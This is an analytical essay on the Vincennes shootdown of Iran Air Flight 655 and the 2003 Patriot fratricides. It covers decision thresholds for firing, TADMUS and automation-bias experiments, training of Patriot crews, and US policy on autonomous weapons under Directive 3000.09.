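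Crowe could reply that the prior odds are too low, because the aircraft had left a military airfield during a battle. They make a great deal of difference:

| Attackers to harmless aircraft, before any reports | Probability with both false reports | Probability without them | M needed to justify firing without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2,000 | 23% | 0.15% | 667F |
| 1 to 200 | 75% | 1.5% | 67F |
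| 1 to 20 | 97% | 13% | 6.7F |
| 1 to 5 | 99% | 38% | 1.7F |

At M = 10F, Crowe is right if there was at least one attacker for every 30 harmless aircraft. Between 25 June and 2 July, the inquiry counted eight F-14 patrols and two scheduled departures of Flight 655, and none of these ten flights is known to have attacked a ship. If one such flight in 31 were an attack, there would still be a 72% chance that all ten would be harmless. The counts therefore neither establish nor refute Crowe's claim, and he offered no figure of his own.

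The example favors Crowe because it removes the false report of a descent without adding the fact that the aircraft was climbing. If attackers at that range climb steadily only a fifth as often as harmless aircraft, the 1.5% falls to 0.3%, and Crowe needs one attacker for every six harmless aircraft. He pointed out that the aircraft was still low enough to attack, so the right ratio may be closer to 1, but it is hard to see how a climb could have been evidence of an attack.

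### Reports that were not independent

The 75% is probably too high even for a captain who believed all three reports. The ratio of 20 for Mode 2 is right only if harmless aircraft rarely seem to send a military reply. If eight of every ten harmless flights over the Gulf from Bandar Abbas were F-14s on patrol, and all of those F-14s sent a Mode 2 reply, the ratio could be no higher than 1.25, and the 75% would fall to 16%. The reply was evidence of an F-14, but only weak evidence that the F-14 was attacking. Crowe noted that the F-4s that threatened American ships on 18 April had sent no IFF reply, which further weakens the link between Mode 2 and an attack.

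Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each report would have been equally likely regardless of the others. The Vincennes crew had already heard that the aircraft was an F-14 when they began to report a descent, and the inquiry suspected that the first report had influenced the second. If a crew wrongly reports a descent for 10% of harmless aircraft, but for 50% of those it already believes to be fighters, the ratio for the descent falls from 10 to 2, and the 75% becomes 38%.

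Agreement among the crew raises the same difficulty as agreement between the batteries near Karbala. Three other watchstanders supported the petty officer's report of a descent, but Crowe conceded that they might not have reached that conclusion independently. Four independent reports, each with a ratio of 10, would have raised the probability to 99.97%. If the other three were repeating what they had heard over the headsets, their reports added no evidence and the probability stayed at 75%. Elkan notes that computer programs that assume independence usually give probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

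### The option of checking

The formula allows only two choices, firing and holding fire, but a captain can often check something first. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), by the physicians Pauker and Kassirer, covers a similar choice in medicine. When a further test is available, a doctor needs two thresholds. The doctor should do nothing below the lower one, test between the two, and treat at once above the higher one.

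Rogers did something like this at 20 miles, when he had the aircraft illuminated with fire-control radar instead of shooting. In the example, the Mode 2 reply and the silence had by then raised the probability to 23%, above the 9% threshold, so the simple formula would have favored firing. But checking the altitude read-out would have taken a few seconds. If a steady climb is a tenth as common among attackers as among harmless aircraft, seeing one would have cut the probability to 3%, and the formula would have favored holding fire. A check that quick is worth making whenever its result could change the decision, unless the last chance to fire is about to pass.

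### Whose lives count

This leaves open what F and M should include. *Using evidence to make decisions* (2020) describes a commander choosing how much evidence a radar-targeting program needs before it directs him to fire. A stricter standard spares more friendly pilots but lets more enemies through. Since a false alarm may kill one of the commander's own pilots, the article concludes that "values are inherent" in the choice. For the crew of the Vincennes, the people at risk from a false alarm were strangers, who are easier to leave out of the calculation.

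These thresholds count only deaths and weigh every life equally. If a wrong shot kills 290 people, as on Flight 655, and wrongly holding fire kills 37, as on the Stark, a captain should fire only if he is at least 89% sure the aircraft is hostile. If wrongly holding fire would kill 300 people, the threshold is 49%. If the probability that the aircraft is hostile is 1.5%, firing is justified only if holding fire against an attacker would kill more than 19,000 people. Even for a captain who counted a passenger's life as a tenth of a sailor's, the number would be more than 1,900, far more people than a cruiser carries.

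Wrongly shooting down a patrolling F-14 would kill its crew of two, so with M = 37 the threshold drops to 5%. This is a serious problem for Crowe's view that the captain had to treat an "unidentified assumed hostile" the same way as an F-14, because an unidentified aircraft might have hundreds of passengers on board. The F-14 label made an attack seem more likely and a mistake seem much less deadly.

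A captain has reasons to give his own crew extra weight. They depend on him, and the rules of engagement made defending his ship his primary responsibility. Rogers also controlled two other American warships, which Fogarty thought intensified his sense of duty. But the passengers, unlike the sailors, were not armed or trained for danger, and they had no say in the rules that put them at risk. The reviewers did give passengers some weight. Fogarty praised Rogers for delaying his shot because the delay showed that he understood how serious the consequences could be. If a harmless aircraft counted for nothing, the threshold for firing would be zero and there would be no reason to issue warnings.

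The risk of escalation can raise both costs. After an Iranian mine damaged USS Samuel B. Roberts in April 1988, the United States attacked two Iranian oil platforms, then sank or badly damaged two Iranian frigates and a missile boat. A successful attack on Vincennes might have started another round of fighting, which adds to M. But shooting down an airliner, or a fighter on patrol, could also have provoked retaliation, so the risk of escalation doesn't necessarily favor firing.

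A ballistic missile aimed at a camp of 4,000 soldiers could kill a great many people, so even a low probability that the target is one can justify firing. The anti-radiation missile that hit a Patriot radar in 2003 injured nobody. If such a hit killed one person on average and a wrong shot killed the two men in a Tornado, firing would save lives on average only when the target was more than 67% likely to be a missile. This estimate leaves out the loss of the radar, which could expose the troops it protects to the next ballistic missile, and one hit is little evidence of what others would do. Still, the rules let Patriot crews fire on the software's label alone at a target labelled as an anti-radiation missile, even though the harm from a wrong shot was greater, relative to the harm from holding fire, than with a ballistic missile.

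Governments can also shift the burden of avoiding mistakes onto others. Fogarty proposed presuming aircraft from Iran harmless only above 25,000 feet, which would have required airliners to climb to that height over land before crossing the Gulf, although Flight 655's route was only 123 nautical miles long. The Navy would have had fewer doubtful aircraft to judge, but airlines and their passengers would have had longer flights that used more fuel. General Crist rejected sending Iran such a message directly because officials were already raising these matters through ICAO.

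### Caution or exaggerated fear

A captain may fire early because he badly wants to avoid a miss or because he thinks attacks are more common than they are, and it is very hard to tell which from his decisions. Under the formula, he should fire when the odds of an attack, multiplied by M/F, are greater than 1, so overestimating the prior odds tenfold has exactly the same effect as counting a miss as ten times as bad. For example, a captain who believes there is one attacker for every 200 harmless aircraft, and counts a miss as 67 times as bad as a false alarm, will fire on the same evidence as one who believes there is one attacker for every 20 and counts a miss as 6.7 times as bad.

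Rogers's decisions fit several combinations of starting odds and error costs. In the example, he held his fire when the odds were 0.3 and fired when they were 3, so he would have considered a miss between a third as bad and 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. If he started with odds ten times higher, the same decisions imply that he considered a false alarm at least three times as bad as a miss. Both inferences assume that he held fire at 20 miles because of the odds, not because he still had time to wait.

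The memory of Stark may have made an attack seem more likely, by showing that aircraft do attack American ships, and may have made failing to fire on a real attacker seem worse, by showing that sailors die when a captain waits. Fogarty listed Stark among the sixteen considerations behind the decision without separating the two effects, and none of the sixteen is an estimate of how likely an attack was. If crews recorded such estimates during exercises and patrols, investigators could compare them with what the aircraft turned out to be.

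The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A crew that overestimates the number of attackers needs better information about ordinary traffic, and Fogarty found that American ships in the Gulf had too little current information on airline schedules, routes and transponder codes. That information would not change the behavior of a crew that judges the danger correctly but fears failing to stop an attack above all else, so its superiors would have to tell it how much risk to accept. The Navy's treatment of Stark's captain also gave others a personal reason to shoot early, however accurately they judged the odds.

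## Experiments and field tests on crews, displays and automated advice

The inquiries could establish what the Vincennes and Patriot crews believed, but not whether a different display or better training would have changed the outcome. Experiments can come close to testing this. After its two disasters in the Gulf, the US Navy started a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) names both Stark and Vincennes as the program's origin, so the researchers had to reduce two opposite errors, failing to fire on an attacker and firing on a civilian aircraft. Making crews slower to fire would have reduced the risk of another Vincennes but increased the risk of another Stark.

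### Errors in the simulator

Hutchins and colleagues counted about twelve kinds of information that officers use to judge a contact, and argued that two or three of them are seldom enough. Officers generally treat an aircraft above 20,000 feet as harmless and one below 10,000 feet as a possible threat, but many aircraft fly in between, as Flight 655 did. An aircraft that slows down at low altitude may be lining up an attack or doing something innocent. The researchers thought officers could learn more from changes over time than from any single reading, but officers using the Navy's displays had to work out those changes in their heads.

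The TADMUS program first tested experienced officers with existing equipment, in simulated missions near a coast with many ambiguous contacts. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that officers confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, forgot whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and attributed one aircraft's actions to another. Some kept their first assessment of a contact whatever they learned later, or judged it by old intelligence.

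Most of these errors have a counterpart on Vincennes, where a track number changed, the crew reported that the climbing airliner was descending, and the F-14 label came from intelligence about a transponder code. Even capable officers made these mistakes in a simulator, where they were in no danger. But the list doesn't include how often each error occurred, so it can't show whether the Vincennes crew did worse than others would have.

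### A display that shows change

The program's designers built a prototype display that arranged data the ship already had and left the decisions to the officers. An arrow beside each track showed whether the aircraft was climbing, level or descending, which Captain Rogers's large displays on Vincennes had not shown. A side view plotted the aircraft's height against its distance from the ship, along with its past path and the reach of its weapons. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, and the assumptions an officer would have to make to accept it.

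Eight expert Navy teams tried an early version in a simulator. Each team was built around a captain and the tactical action officer who directs the ship's weapons for him. The teams ran four peacekeeping scenarios crowded with contacts, two with the prototype added to their usual displays and two with the usual displays alone. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favor either arrangement. With the prototype, teams needed significantly fewer messages to clarify what was happening, identified significantly more critical contacts early, and took significantly more defensive actions against imminent threats. Observers who checked once a minute found the officers looking at the new display 66% of the time.

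Each of the eight teams served as its own comparison, which makes the result more convincing than the small number of teams might suggest. But the people who designed the display also ran the trial, and the main results bear more on Stark's error than on Vincennes's. A crew that identifies threats sooner and defends itself more often will miss fewer attackers, but it may also fire at more harmless aircraft if the display makes the crew quicker to act on every contact. None of the three headline results is a count of wrong shots, which would be needed to tell whether it does.

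The trial could not separate the effects of the display's parts either. The designers learned that officers disliked one part, a row of colored squares that showed how well a contact fitted a template of known threats. Of all the parts, this one came closest to classifying the contact for the officers. The designers dropped it from the next version.

The program also developed training. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith, 1999) described a planned final trial of the display and training together. It would compare eight six-person teams that had both with eight that had neither, in four half-hour scenarios set in the Persian Gulf. The participants were all experienced officers at the Navy's school for surface warfare. The training took five and a half hours, nearly half of it in the simulator, where teams briefed themselves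 before a scenario and critiqued their own performance afterwards.

The display could replay a scenario and pause it at the hardest moments. One such moment arose because the exercise's rules of engagement required officers to check that an aircraft had left its own country's airspace before warning it. In the Gulf, an aircraft could often launch a weapon before leaving that airspace, and inexperienced students handled this badly.

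Only four teams had finished when Johnston and colleagues wrote. No group received the training alone, so even a clear difference between the groups would not have shown whether the training or the display caused it. Johnston and colleagues reported that earlier TADMUS studies had found that the training and the display each helped separately.

### Bias or pattern matching

The display's designers relied on the work of the psychologist Gary Klein, who studied how experienced people such as firefighters and military commanders decide under pressure. Klein and other researchers of "naturalistic" decision-making found that experts typically recognize a situation as familiar, recall what usually works, and quickly check whether it would work now. They rarely list their options, weigh each one and choose the best, as classical decision theory recommends.

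Naval officers seem to fit this account. Morrison and colleagues cite an analysis by Kaempf, Wolf and Miller, who found that officers matched what they saw to earlier experience in 87% of the steps they took to assess a situation. In another 12%, they built a story to explain facts that fitted no pattern. When choosing what to do, they recognized a suitable tactic from the rules of engagement 94% of the time.

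On this view, the Vincennes crew reasoned as experts normally do when they matched the aircraft's silence and direct approach to the pattern of an attack. Their experience misled them because it included many examples of attackers and very few of airliners that looked like attackers. The rival explanation is confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and accept whatever supports an existing belief. Fogarty's inquiry favored a version of this called scenario fulfillment, in which people read new data so that they fit the story they already believe.

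The percentages don't settle the dispute, because they describe how officers think, not how often they are right. Researchers on the same program admired Klein's theory, but they also saw officers hold on to a first assessment despite contrary evidence, and they listed this as bias. The two explanations can also apply to different errors by the same crew. An officer who believed the F-14 label could reasonably read radio silence as a threat, because silence from a fighter means something different than silence from an airliner. Pattern matching can therefore explain why the crew thought the aircraft was attacking. It doesn't explain well why they called a climb a descent, because rising altitude readings show a climb whatever the aircraft is.

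A mix-up between two aircraft would explain the reported descent without any bias. Dotterway's Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992), compared the ship's recorded data statistically with witnesses' recollections. She concluded that the crew had failed to tell two aircraft apart and that stress mattered less than the Navy had first thought. Her analysis supported Rogers, who blamed the changed track number. An officer could have watched the right symbol on the large displays while someone read him another aircraft's altitude, but this is unproven. Dotterway had only unclassified records and interviews with Rogers, who had an obvious interest in the answer. Also, anyone who called up the other aircraft should have noticed that it was about 100 miles too far away.

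An experiment could test whether the label "F-14" leads crews to misreport altitude. Researchers would show every crew the same contact, label it "F-14" for half of them and "unknown" for the rest, and count the wrong altitude reports. If the label made no difference, memory or track numbers would be the more likely cause. The TADMUS display trial varied the equipment, so it could not test this.

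### Advice from a machine

Patriot crews in 2003 had the opposite problem, because their equipment mislabeled aircraft. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka had described this kind of error as automation bias, which is using a machine's output in place of "vigilant information seeking and processing". People either fail to act because the machine gave no alert, or act on an alert that is wrong.

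Most early experiments used pilots or small American samples. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, each participant judged ten aircraft in partly hidden pictures, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

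The researchers expected people with a little knowledge of AI to trust it most, and found a similar pattern. The estimated chance that people would change their answers after advice from the AI was 20% among those with the least background in AI, 25% among those with a moderate amount, and 16% among those with the most. People who did well in practice also changed their answers less often. The rate was 18% for those who got every practice aircraft right, compared with more than 25% for those who got them all wrong.

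Changing an answer can be reasonable, however. Participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Switching rates therefore measure how much people relied on the adviser, but are weak evidence of whether they relied on it too much.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) more directly measured how often people change their answers to follow wrong advice from an AI. In May 2025, the researchers gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, the same task as in the earlier survey. They compared the cadets with 702 people from that survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university, using only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the advice against the picture. The cadets made the error in 20 of 516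 trials (3.9%) and the survey participants in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%), but those totals include trials in which the advice was right. Looking only at trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI, the researchers estimated that cadets made the error in 8.3% of trials and the survey participants in 18.2%.

The researchers suggest that military training may explain the gap, but say they can't prove it. Cadets were much better at the task in practice, scoring 77% against the public's 52%. They also took the survey three years after the public did, when AI had become far more familiar, and the 45% of invited cadets who completed it were volunteers. The statistical adjustment can remove only some of these differences.

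Kahn and colleagues report that the public and the cadets both rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that training reduces excessive trust but does not fix excessive distrust. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But their totals are close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, which should be about 1,560 for the public and 520 for the cadets. If they counted all of those rounds, the 45% includes people who were right at first, heard the AI agree and kept their answer, which is not distrust.

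Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5%) as when told it was still in testing (4.6%). Kahn and colleagues see this as well-judged trust. It was a reasonable response to what the cadets had heard, but the description had no connection with the adviser's accuracy, which the researchers set at random. Patriot crews in 2003 had also heard from their own army that the system was reliable. Officers who adjust their trust to what the institution tells them will do badly when the institution is wrong. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and note that orders to trust a system too much would cause errors even if the operator had no bias.

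They also cite the Vincennes as a case of people rejecting a correct machine, saying that Aegis identified Flight 655 as a civilian airliner and the crew overrode it. But Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so the crew had no correct identification to reject. The crew did misreport the altitude, which Aegis gave correctly.

*Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants labeled simulated tracks "hostile" or "non-hostile" by following a decision tree, a fixed series of questions about each track's measurements. The researchers estimated the participants' hit and false alarm rates at four levels of workload, then used these estimates to compare policies for sharing the work between a person and the automation.

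Even someone who followed the tree perfectly would catch only 87% of hostile tracks and would raise a false alarm on 4.6% of harmless ones. With one attacker for every 200 harmless aircraft, as in the earlier example for Vincennes, only about 9% of that person's "hostile" labels would be right.

### Hawley and the Patriot crews

Participants in these experiments had to respond to every aircraft. But a Patriot crew mostly monitors a system that needs no intervention, for hours or weeks. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on this problem for more than 35 years and led the Army's effort to improve crews' vigilance after the 2003 shootdowns. The general who requested that work wanted to know how to keep soldiers alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

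*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the mode's rules for engaging targets came from Safeguard. Safeguard could fire freely because, in a nuclear war, a miss would have been catastrophic and almost any risk of a wrong shot was acceptable. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, where misidentification is much more likely and a wrong shot kills an ally. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed when the Army used Patriot against Iraqi Scuds in 1991, and Hawley thinks the Army came home with too much confidence in the system.

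Hawley gives several reasons why people who monitor a mostly correct system become bad at correcting it. Staying alert is tiring when nothing happens, and after a long run of correct results operators come to believe that checks are unnecessary. They also lose practice at the work the machine now does. When something goes wrong, they notice it late and need time to rebuild their picture of the situation, when they may have only a minute to act. Hawley therefore rejects the usual assumption that automation requires less skill, because the operator must understand both the air battle and the software well enough to know when the software is wrong. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever the official policy on human control.

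Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review of research on other kinds of automation, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

Hawley's account of the F/A-18 agrees with what Riggs's anonymous sources said, and explains why an order to make the launchers ready was enough to fire them. After the loss of the Tornado, he writes, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so the software could stay in automatic mode but nothing would launch until somebody took a second look. The officer who gave the order to make them ready near Karbala meant only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not stopping the engagement after launch, which Hawley thought was unfair.

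Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference, much as Postol had suspected. Hawley was close to the Army's investigation but does not cite its documents.

Hawley would first admit to crews that the system makes mistakes, so that they learn from experience when to trust it. He wants long, hands-on training built around difficult and unusual cases. He says that before 2003 the Army taught rote drills and aimed to certify crews quickly, and that its personnel system moved soldiers on before they became expert. He also criticizes the military habit of fixing a system's requirements years before soldiers use it, because the problems of working with automation often appear only once soldiers are using the system.

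His argument is based on experience and published research, not on a trial comparing crews trained his way with crews trained the old way. It deserves weight because he made it before the events in Iraq. He warned about automated air defense in a 1992 paper, and a specialist on the Army's investigation told him it had "predicted everything that happened" to Patriot there. He does not oppose all automation, because he thinks a crew that trusts the system too little could be overwhelmed by a large salvo of ballistic missiles.

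### Rare attacks and frequent ones

Hawley's main worry, rare errors during long periods of quiet, is very difficult to reproduce in a laboratory. In the TADMUS training scenarios, a team faced three critical events in half an hour. In Iraq, about 60 Patriot units faced nine missiles in 30 days, or one missile for every 200 days a unit spent on watch. A volunteer who knows that something will happen in the next few minutes is already alert, so these experiments probably underestimate how often a real crew would notice a threat too late.

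Frequent attacks in a simulator can also distort the false alarm rate. They justify firing on weaker evidence, so the simulator's rate could be higher than the real one. But a real attack may frighten a crew into firing sooner, which would raise the real rate. Nobody can safely measure which effect is larger.

The West Point cadets received bonus points worth 0.1% of their course marks for completing the survey, and most needed about 12 minutes. Their mistakes endangered no one, and they did not have to justify them to a superior. The survey also tested only one of the two forms of automation bias. Participants always answered before they saw the advice, so the survey could not show whether people overlook an enemy when the system gives no warning. Comparisons between groups in an experiment are more reliable than the error rates it measures, because both groups face the same artificial conditions.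 A difference between groups in a simulator is some reason to expect a difference in combat, but it does not show how large that difference would be.

### Changes to equipment and rules

After 1988 the Navy used TADMUS findings mainly for training. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris described a self-paced onboard trainer based on the program's experiments. Budget cuts and smaller crews had left ships to do more of their own training. The wider lesson about design spread slowly. According to *Machine Failing*, after the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker in 2017, the Navy criticized in its review a "tendency of designers to add automation" without considering its effect on trained operators.

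Singer (2005) reported in *Congress Wants More Details on Missile Defense Work* that, after 2003, the House Armed Services Committee told the Army to submit test results showing that its fixes to Patriot worked, with yearly updates until it had solved the problem. The committee also asked the Pentagon for a report on improving the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft to air-defense batteries.

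The quickest change was to the rules. After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot units in Iraq, took away their authority to fire, even in self-defense. Crews could no longer fire without permission, as one had when it destroyed the Tornado. But a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to ask permission, and Hawley thought the change took Patriot out of the fight. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the new rule was never tested against them. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Air Force still held the authority to fire.

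The Defense Science Board's return corridors avoid the identification problem by telling crews where to expect friendly aircraft. Almost everything inside a corridor is friendly, so a missing IFF reply there is weak evidence of an attack. But an aircraft outside the corridor looks more suspicious than before, and a damaged one may be unable to choose its route. A corridor also helps only if crews take it into account. Flight 655 was inside an established airway, and Crowe thought this meant little.

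Mode 5, the newer encrypted form of IFF, makes a friendly reply harder to imitate. It helps less when an aircraft's reply never reaches the crew. In 2024, Gettysburg's equipment sometimes failed to show Mode 5 replies, and the watch treated missing replies from American jets as a sign of missiles.

Hawley reported that the Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its training, and that instructors taught soldiers to question the system's classification of a track. But the courses did not become much longer, and the Army did not adopt the new approach he had recommended.

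*Patriot/MEADS*, a 2010 report by the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, evaluated an upgrade to Patriot's software that the Army had tested at White Sands, New Mexico, between November 2009 and July 2010. For the first time, the operational test linked two simulated batteries so that battalion headquarters received a combined picture from both, the kind of connection through which a false track had spread near Karbala. Patriot did better than before against some types of threat and worse against others. The office could not determine how well the whole system worked against aircraft, cruise missiles or anti-radiation missiles, because the necessary data on its interceptors did not exist. It also found that Patriot's complexity "has exceeded the current operator capabilities and training".

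The Army also fired Patriot missiles at test targets, and most of the shots succeeded. Such tests don't show whether a crew would choose the right target, and the testing largely did not cover the problems of 2003. The office was still asking the Army to test Patriot in exercises with allies and the other services, to make its simulators reproduce IFF, and to carry out a flight test against an anti-radiation missile target. The Army had satisfactorily dealt with only two of ten earlier recommendations.

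That verdict applies to an old version of the software, and the Army planned to test the next one in 2011. Hawley wrote in 2017 that incidents like those in Iraq still occurred in operational tests of Patriot upgrades, but he did not say how many. They were most common when a test departed from its script and crews met a situation they had not been trained for.

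## What the cases suggest for machines that respond to threats on their own

The two American cases, Vincennes and Patriot, could be used to argue both for and against building a machine that fires without a crew. Captain Rogers of the Vincennes might have spared Flight 655 if he had relied on his ship's computers instead of his crew, as Fogarty acknowledged. But the Patriot crews might have spared the Tornado and the F/A-18 if they had doubted their computers.

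Aegis, however, only measured the aircraft it tracked, whereas Patriot's software also labeled them. A machine that responds on its own has to measure and label an object, then apply a rule for firing. Engineers and commanders write the labeling criteria and the firing rule before they know what the machine will encounter.

### The same aircraft without a crew

A program that received everything Aegis recorded about Flight 655 and could launch missiles itself would have opened a track at 47 miles and kept it when the track number changed. It would have matched only the civil Mode 3 reply to the airliner, because the military reply came through a separate box that a sailor tuned by hand. It would have recorded a steady climb and no answer to the warnings. So it would have been tracking an unidentified aircraft, not labeled an F-14, that was flying straight at the ship from an airfield that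 Iran's air force also used.

Whether the program fired would then have depended on its rule. Admiral Crowe thought the aircraft's approach, the airfield it came from, its silence, the lack of identification and the fight with the gunboats were enough to justify firing. A program with that rule and a limit of 20 miles, the distance Rogers had given Less, would have shot down the airliner about a minute and a half earlier than Rogers did. Rogers waited because nobody had detected a fighter's radar, and the program would have waited only if its rule had included that condition. A program that required a positive sign of attack, such as a descent or a fighter's radar signal, would not have fired on the airliner, but it would also have let an attacker flying level with its radar off come just as close.

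A program that calculated probabilities would need someone to tell it how common attackers are. The worked example for Vincennes treats a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm. Under that assumption, a program with correct data fires if there is one attacker for every 20 harmless aircraft and holds fire if there is one for every 200. A program that also accepted labels from the crew would have accepted the mistaken F-14 tag along with the correct data.

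The Tornado's fate would have been much the same if the missile battery had had no crew. The rules already allowed fire on the software's classification alone, so a program would have launched at once, whereas the crew had about a minute. A program would have done better only if it had been written to hold fire until the last useful moment, which a computer can calculate and wait for without firing early under pressure. The Ministry of Defence thought that a delay would probably have led the software to reclassify the aircraft.

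If Hawley and Riggs's sources are right, the software near Karbala launched at Lieutenant White's F/A-18 without an order to fire, after an officer had only ordered the launchers made ready. Alpha Battery's launchers would presumably have fired at the other F/A-18 too if officers had not checked its flight data. The data that cleared the second jet were already in the system, but apparently the software did not have to compare them with the jet's label before launching.

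A program in the operator's place over Tehran would have had the same misaligned radar, but it could still have ruled out a cruise missile if its criteria covered climb and speed. More simply, a program that needed permission to fire would have kept waiting when the message to the coordination center failed, whereas the operator, who was under the same order, fired without permission. However, an enemy who jams the radio can keep such a battery from firing at all.

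The consoles on Gettysburg labeled the jets "unknown". A program that fired only at contacts labeled "hostile" would not have fired, while one that treated every silent, approaching contact as a missile would probably have fired at all three jets. The Navy has not published enough about how the crew got from "unknown" to "cruise missile" to show which rule was closer to their reasoning.

### Whether a person can act as the brake

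Paul Scharre led the Pentagon group that drafted the first American policy on autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he argues that the danger of such a weapon depends on how much damage it can do before somebody stops it. If a person has to approve each target, a mistake ends with one engagement unless the person approves another. A weapon that chooses its own targets can repeat the mistake until it runs out of missiles, and others of the same type can repeat it at the same time. Scharre expects complex systems to fail sooner or later in ways that testing did not reveal, so he wants a person there as a fail-safe.

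People don't always stop after one engagement either. Gettysburg's crew fired at a second jet about a minute after the first, and the pilot over Kuwait reportedly shot down three. In both cases someone approved each shot, but nothing happened between shots to change their minds. Scharre's fail-safe works best when the person has information the weapon lacks, as Alpha Battery's officers did once they opened the flight data.

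Scharre's and Hawley's arguments are compatible. Scharre explains why the weapon needs a human supervisor as a fail-safe. Hawley doubts that a poorly trained crew will be able to fill that role, and he explains why the armed forces have to train crews for years. If they won't, they should plan as though the weapon had no supervisor.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit*. The weapon's sensors detect features such as speed, shape or heat and compare them with a stored target profile. By this definition, Patriot was an autonomous weapon whenever its software could launch without a further order, and its criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were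 a target profile.

In 2021, the ICRC asked governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the kinds of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on use where civilians are present, as well as supervision by someone able to intervene in time. In 1988, air corridors covered more than half of the Gulf, so the limit on use near civilians would have almost always kept a cruiser there from switching on an automatic mode against aircraft. It would not have protected the Tornado, whose crew were combatants flying where there were few if any airliners. Commanders would need separate rules to prevent fratricide.

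Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, thinks machines could eventually do better than soldiers. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he cites Vincennes as an example of scenario fulfillment, the habit of fitting new facts to an expected story, and argues that a robot need not have this habit. The airliner's recorded altitude supports him, since no program reading it would have reported a descent. Patriot's record supports him less, because the system classified anything close enough to its stored description of a threat as a missile, much as the Vincennes crew fitted new facts to what they expected.

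Arkin's better argument is that a robot does not have to protect its own life, so it can hold fire when it is unsure. In the threshold formula, this greatly reduces the harm from failing to shoot a real attacker, so a shot requires a higher probability that the target is hostile. But this advantage disappears when the machine is defending people, because an automatic weapon on a cruiser would have to give the crew's lives the same weight as a captain would.

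Baker Spring, an analyst at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, told SpaceNews that Patriot had probably saved hundreds of lives in Iraq, and he hoped the Pentagon would not respond to the accidents by slowing future operations. Philip Coyle told the same publication that giving operators more say need not add much time. Both could be right, because a ballistic missile left the crew very little time, while the subsonic Tornado left them about a minute.

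### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon sets American policy on these weapons in Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Pentagon officials often cite a requirement for a "human in the loop", but the directive does not require a person to approve each target, so Michael Horowitz (2025) was right to call the supposed requirement a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

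The U.S. Defense Department's main check on new autonomous weapons is a review by senior officials. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it, along with two under secretaries each time. Certain uses are exempt from this review, including local defense of crewed bases and vehicles against very fast or very numerous attacks, as long as the targets are equipment rather than people and an operator supervises. A Patriot battery in automatic mode, with a crew able to stop it, closely fits this exemption.

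The exemption depends on what the weapon is meant to shoot at, and a missile counts as equipment. If the software mistakes a Tornado with two people aboard for a missile, the weapon's category doesn't change. The exemption therefore covers the kind of weapon that killed friendly aircrew in 2003. A reason to exempt such weapons is that they also stopped ballistic missiles, and operators are least able to help when many missiles arrive at once.

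The exemption has grown since 2012, when the Department of Defense limited it to defending crewed installations and platforms. The 2023 text also covers networked defense, in which the weapon is not at the base or ship it protects, and the defense of drones and uncrewed vessels. The clause on drones doesn't mention fast or numerous attacks. Defending drones is the exempt use with the weakest case for firing early, because failing to stop an attack would destroy equipment but, at least directly, kill no one. If the threshold formula counted only deaths, it would never justify risking an airliner to save a drone.

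Exempt weapons still have to meet the directive's other requirements, and several of them correspond to failures in the cases:

| Requirement in the 2023 text | Case that it bears on |
|---|---|
| Operators get clear feedback on the system's status | Gettysburg's watch did not know that IFF was faulty |
| Operators can see which actions they must take and which the system will take | Near Karbala, an order to make launchers ready was apparently enough to fire them |
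| Officials monitor whether a changed environment calls for new tests | False missile tracks appeared in Jordan and Kuwait before the invasion |
| Relevant personnel can audit the technology and its data | Data recorders in Echo Battery's battalion were reportedly not working |

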